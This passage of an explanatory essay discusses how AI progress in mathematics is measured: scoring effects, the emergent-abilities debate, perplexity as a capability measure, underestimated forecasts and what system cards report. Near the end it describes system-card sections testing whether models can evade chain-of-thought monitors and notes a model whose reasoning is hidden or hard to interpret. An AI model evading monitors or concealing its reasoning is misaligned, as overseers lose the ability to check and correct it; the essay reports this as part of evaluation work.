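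| Average mark with partial credit | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The all-or-nothing score gains less than 11 points as the average mark rises from 50% to 80%, and almost 80 more as the mark rises from 80% to 99%.

Accuracy can give a distorted picture of progress even when every problem has only one step. Suppose every problem on a test takes people 16 minutes, and a model's 50% time horizon starts at 1 minute and doubles every year. If β is 1 in the logistic curve used to estimate horizons, the model's yearly scores are 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The score rises by 5 points in the first year, 17 in each of the fourth and fifth, and 5 in the eighth. Judged by the score, progress would seem to speed up and then slow down, although the horizon doubled every year.

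Epoch AI avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. It has also built a mathematics index that combines tests ranging from the hardest level of the MATH collection to FrontierMath Tier 4. Mixing easy and hard tests makes it less likely that every model will score near 0% or 100%.

Errors in a test can make progress look smaller than it is when scores are near the maximum. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, a gain of 3.8 points, which was more than half of the improvement still possible.

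Different scales can also give different estimates of how much progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when reasoning models appeared, and this agreement makes a real acceleration more likely.

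### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Arithmetic was one of their examples. On one set of problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights got almost every answer wrong, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, testing small models gives little warning of what larger ones will do.

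Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created many of the jumps. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also used more test problems and found that small models were sometimes right. A smaller test could have recorded those models' accuracy as zero.

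Jason Wei answered that partial credit isn't always useful. People who ask for 15 + 23 want 38 and have little use for 37. A model that becomes reliable enough to get whole answers right has therefore crossed a threshold that matters to its users, even if its underlying ability improved gradually. Wei and colleagues had also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer to be right in every part.

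In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The threshold remained even when the researchers used a smoother score, the probability a model gave to the right choice, instead of only marking its answer right or wrong.

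In the network that learned addition on a clock, test loss also dropped suddenly, even though it gives credit for small changes in probability. Progress looked gradual only when researchers used restricted loss to isolate the circular method inside the network. So all-or-nothing scoring explains some jumps, but jumps can also appear when the score is smooth.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and doesn't use test problems. He also wants them to base shared safety standards partly on it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and Pachocki holds that other methods mostly harness the intelligence this stage creates.

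Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a model has processed "30 +" and then gives "40" a probability of 0.5, "=" a probability of 0.8 and "70" a probability of 0.9. The three negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, so the log-perplexity is 0.34. The perplexity is e^0.34, or about 1.4, as if the model were choosing between 1.4 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better.

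OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and OpenAI reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

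The recent fall in perplexity came in the same year as the new theorems, but models had also improved at mathematics over a long period when perplexity hardly moved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models changed little on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years, reasoning models went from a novelty to the standard way of solving hard problems.

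Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection on December 4. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and supports sharing such data. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

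| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o answers without a long chain of thought, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. Better text prediction can't explain the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, gives a rough lower limit on its abilities but no upper limit. He also warns that a cap on loss could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

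In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the measure misses. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their perplexity and release dates. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (plausible range 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in perplexity. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of closed models.

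Perplexity has a further weakness for mathematics because it gives every token the same weight. In a 100-token solution, 99 tokens might be routine and one might be the crucial number. A model that gives each routine token a probability of 0.9 and the crucial number 0.01 has a log-perplexity of 0.150. This falls to 0.105 if the model raises the crucial number's probability to 0.9, and to 0.107 if it instead raises only the routine tokens' probabilities to 0.94. The two improvements lower log-perplexity by almost the same amount, although only the first makes the model likely to get the crucial number right.

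Perplexity also doesn't reflect the benefit of writing useful steps, since Pachocki's post notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce it. It can't distinguish a valid proof from a merely plausible one either. OpenAI measured it on code, which the philosopher Toby Ord considers a problem because recent models train more on code. Ivanov found that the kind of text made little difference for open-weight models, but he tested web text, code and miscellaneous data, so his results don't establish whether the same is true for mathematics.

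Comparing results across companies is even harder. If one company's software splits a text into 100 tokens and another's splits it into 80, the same total error gives the second a 25% higher average per token. Ivanov corrected for this, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's published curves use different data and units, so only their shapes can be compared.

Perplexity may be most informative about what a model can do before it writes. OpenAI found that lower perplexity goes with better no-CoT reasoning, and draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship between the two. If the relationship is reliable, a fall in perplexity would suggest higher no-CoT scores. Developers can also measure no-CoT mathematics directly by giving the model problems to solve without CoT.

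### Forecasts that were too low

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the general public did worst. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he too was far off on FrontierMath. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

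Some of that difference could come from changes to the test. Epoch AI later found fatal errors in 42% of the problems, which Todd couldn't have known when he made his forecast. If models could have solved only the other 58%, a score of 32% would have meant solving about 55% of the sound problems, which is still far below 94%.

There was good evidence that some models relied on shortcuts, both in o3-mini's reasoning and in the first Tier 4 solutions, but it didn't show that later models would have the same weaknesses. People who doubted that models really reason had grounds to expect slow progress, because a model that relies on shortcuts and half-remembered papers might soon run out of problems it can solve that way. Astra, however, went on to solve Jay Pantone's problem without such a shortcut.

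But doubts about how the models reach their answers can't fully explain the low forecasts, because simple extrapolation would also have given low ones. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath problems in November 2024, and GPT-5 solved about 25% of those on the easier tiers in August 2025. Continuing that rise in a straight line for another 13 months gives 58%.

Extrapolating odds gives a very different forecast from extrapolating percentages. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 25% means 1 to 3, so the odds rose about sixteenfold in nine months. At the same pace, they would have reached about 19 to 1 by September 2026, or a score of 95%. The match with the actual 94% is partly luck, since the calculation uses only two early points and Epoch AI corrected the test in between. But the calculation shows that someone could have made a very wrong forecast just by extrapolating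 percentages, without any opinion on whether models reason.

Measuring perplexity hasn't yet solved this problem. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

### Results or process

Sébastien Bubeck's preference for discussing what models can do looks reasonable given these forecasts. People who discounted earlier results because the method seemed wrong made worse predictions than those who extrapolated the trend. On his view, a model that solves a problem has the ability to solve it, whatever its activations look like. Tests can also measure reliability, since an evaluator can run a model a thousand times, change the numbers, or try another branch of mathematics.

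Melanie Mitchell and others who want evidence of how a model reaches its answers are mainly concerned with untested cases. If a model relies on partial rules, an evaluator who sees only correct answers might not know where it will fail. Evidence about process can also reveal progress that doesn't show up in scores, as excluded loss did when a network's test performance seemed stuck.

When a theorem has a complete Lean proof, the result is clearly enough on its own. Evidence about how a model reached its answer matters more when people have to rely on answers they can't check, or have to predict how a model will do on a new kind of problem. But so far, the detailed evidence comes mostly from small networks and older models, and it has been more useful for explaining particular successes and mistakes than for predicting how the next model will perform. Quanta Magazine calls the science of AI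 reasoning "far from settled". For now, a fresh test on the kind of problem in question is usually a better guide than an argument about whether the model reasons.

### What companies and evaluators publish

Developers publish test results in system cards, long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has sections on three mathematics tests: RiemannBench, ArxivMath and the 2026 USAMO. The USAMO requires proofs, so the card includes some process-level evidence, but no section covers a mathematics test taken without written reasoning.

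The card examines the models' chains of thought as part of its safety assessment. It reports how much monitors can learn from the text and how far the model can control what it writes, and includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its summary, Mythos 5's reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on similar questions, including whether the model can evade a monitor and what the UK institute found. This partly meets a request Korbak and colleagues made to developers in 2025. When Astra's hidden reasoning became controversial, Constantin pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Pachocki had co-written that request. OpenAI published its no-CoT results separately, in its November study of monitoring.

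Independent evaluators also measure different things. Epoch AI reports final answers on FrontierMath and uses its general index to estimate how much progress comes from more training compute and how much from better software. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't separate written from unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research measures no-CoT time horizons. METR's latest report concerns AI research and development more than mathematics, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

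Outsiders therefore have to piece together a model's mathematical abilities from documents that use different problems, token limits and versions of the model. Developers could make this much easier by publishing three scores on one set of new problems: without written reasoning, with written reasoning but no tools, and with both written reasoning and tools. Outsiders can't measure the first score on models whose thinking they can't turn off. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside AI companies to verify measurements on models that outsiders can't access, and those auditors could also check this score.
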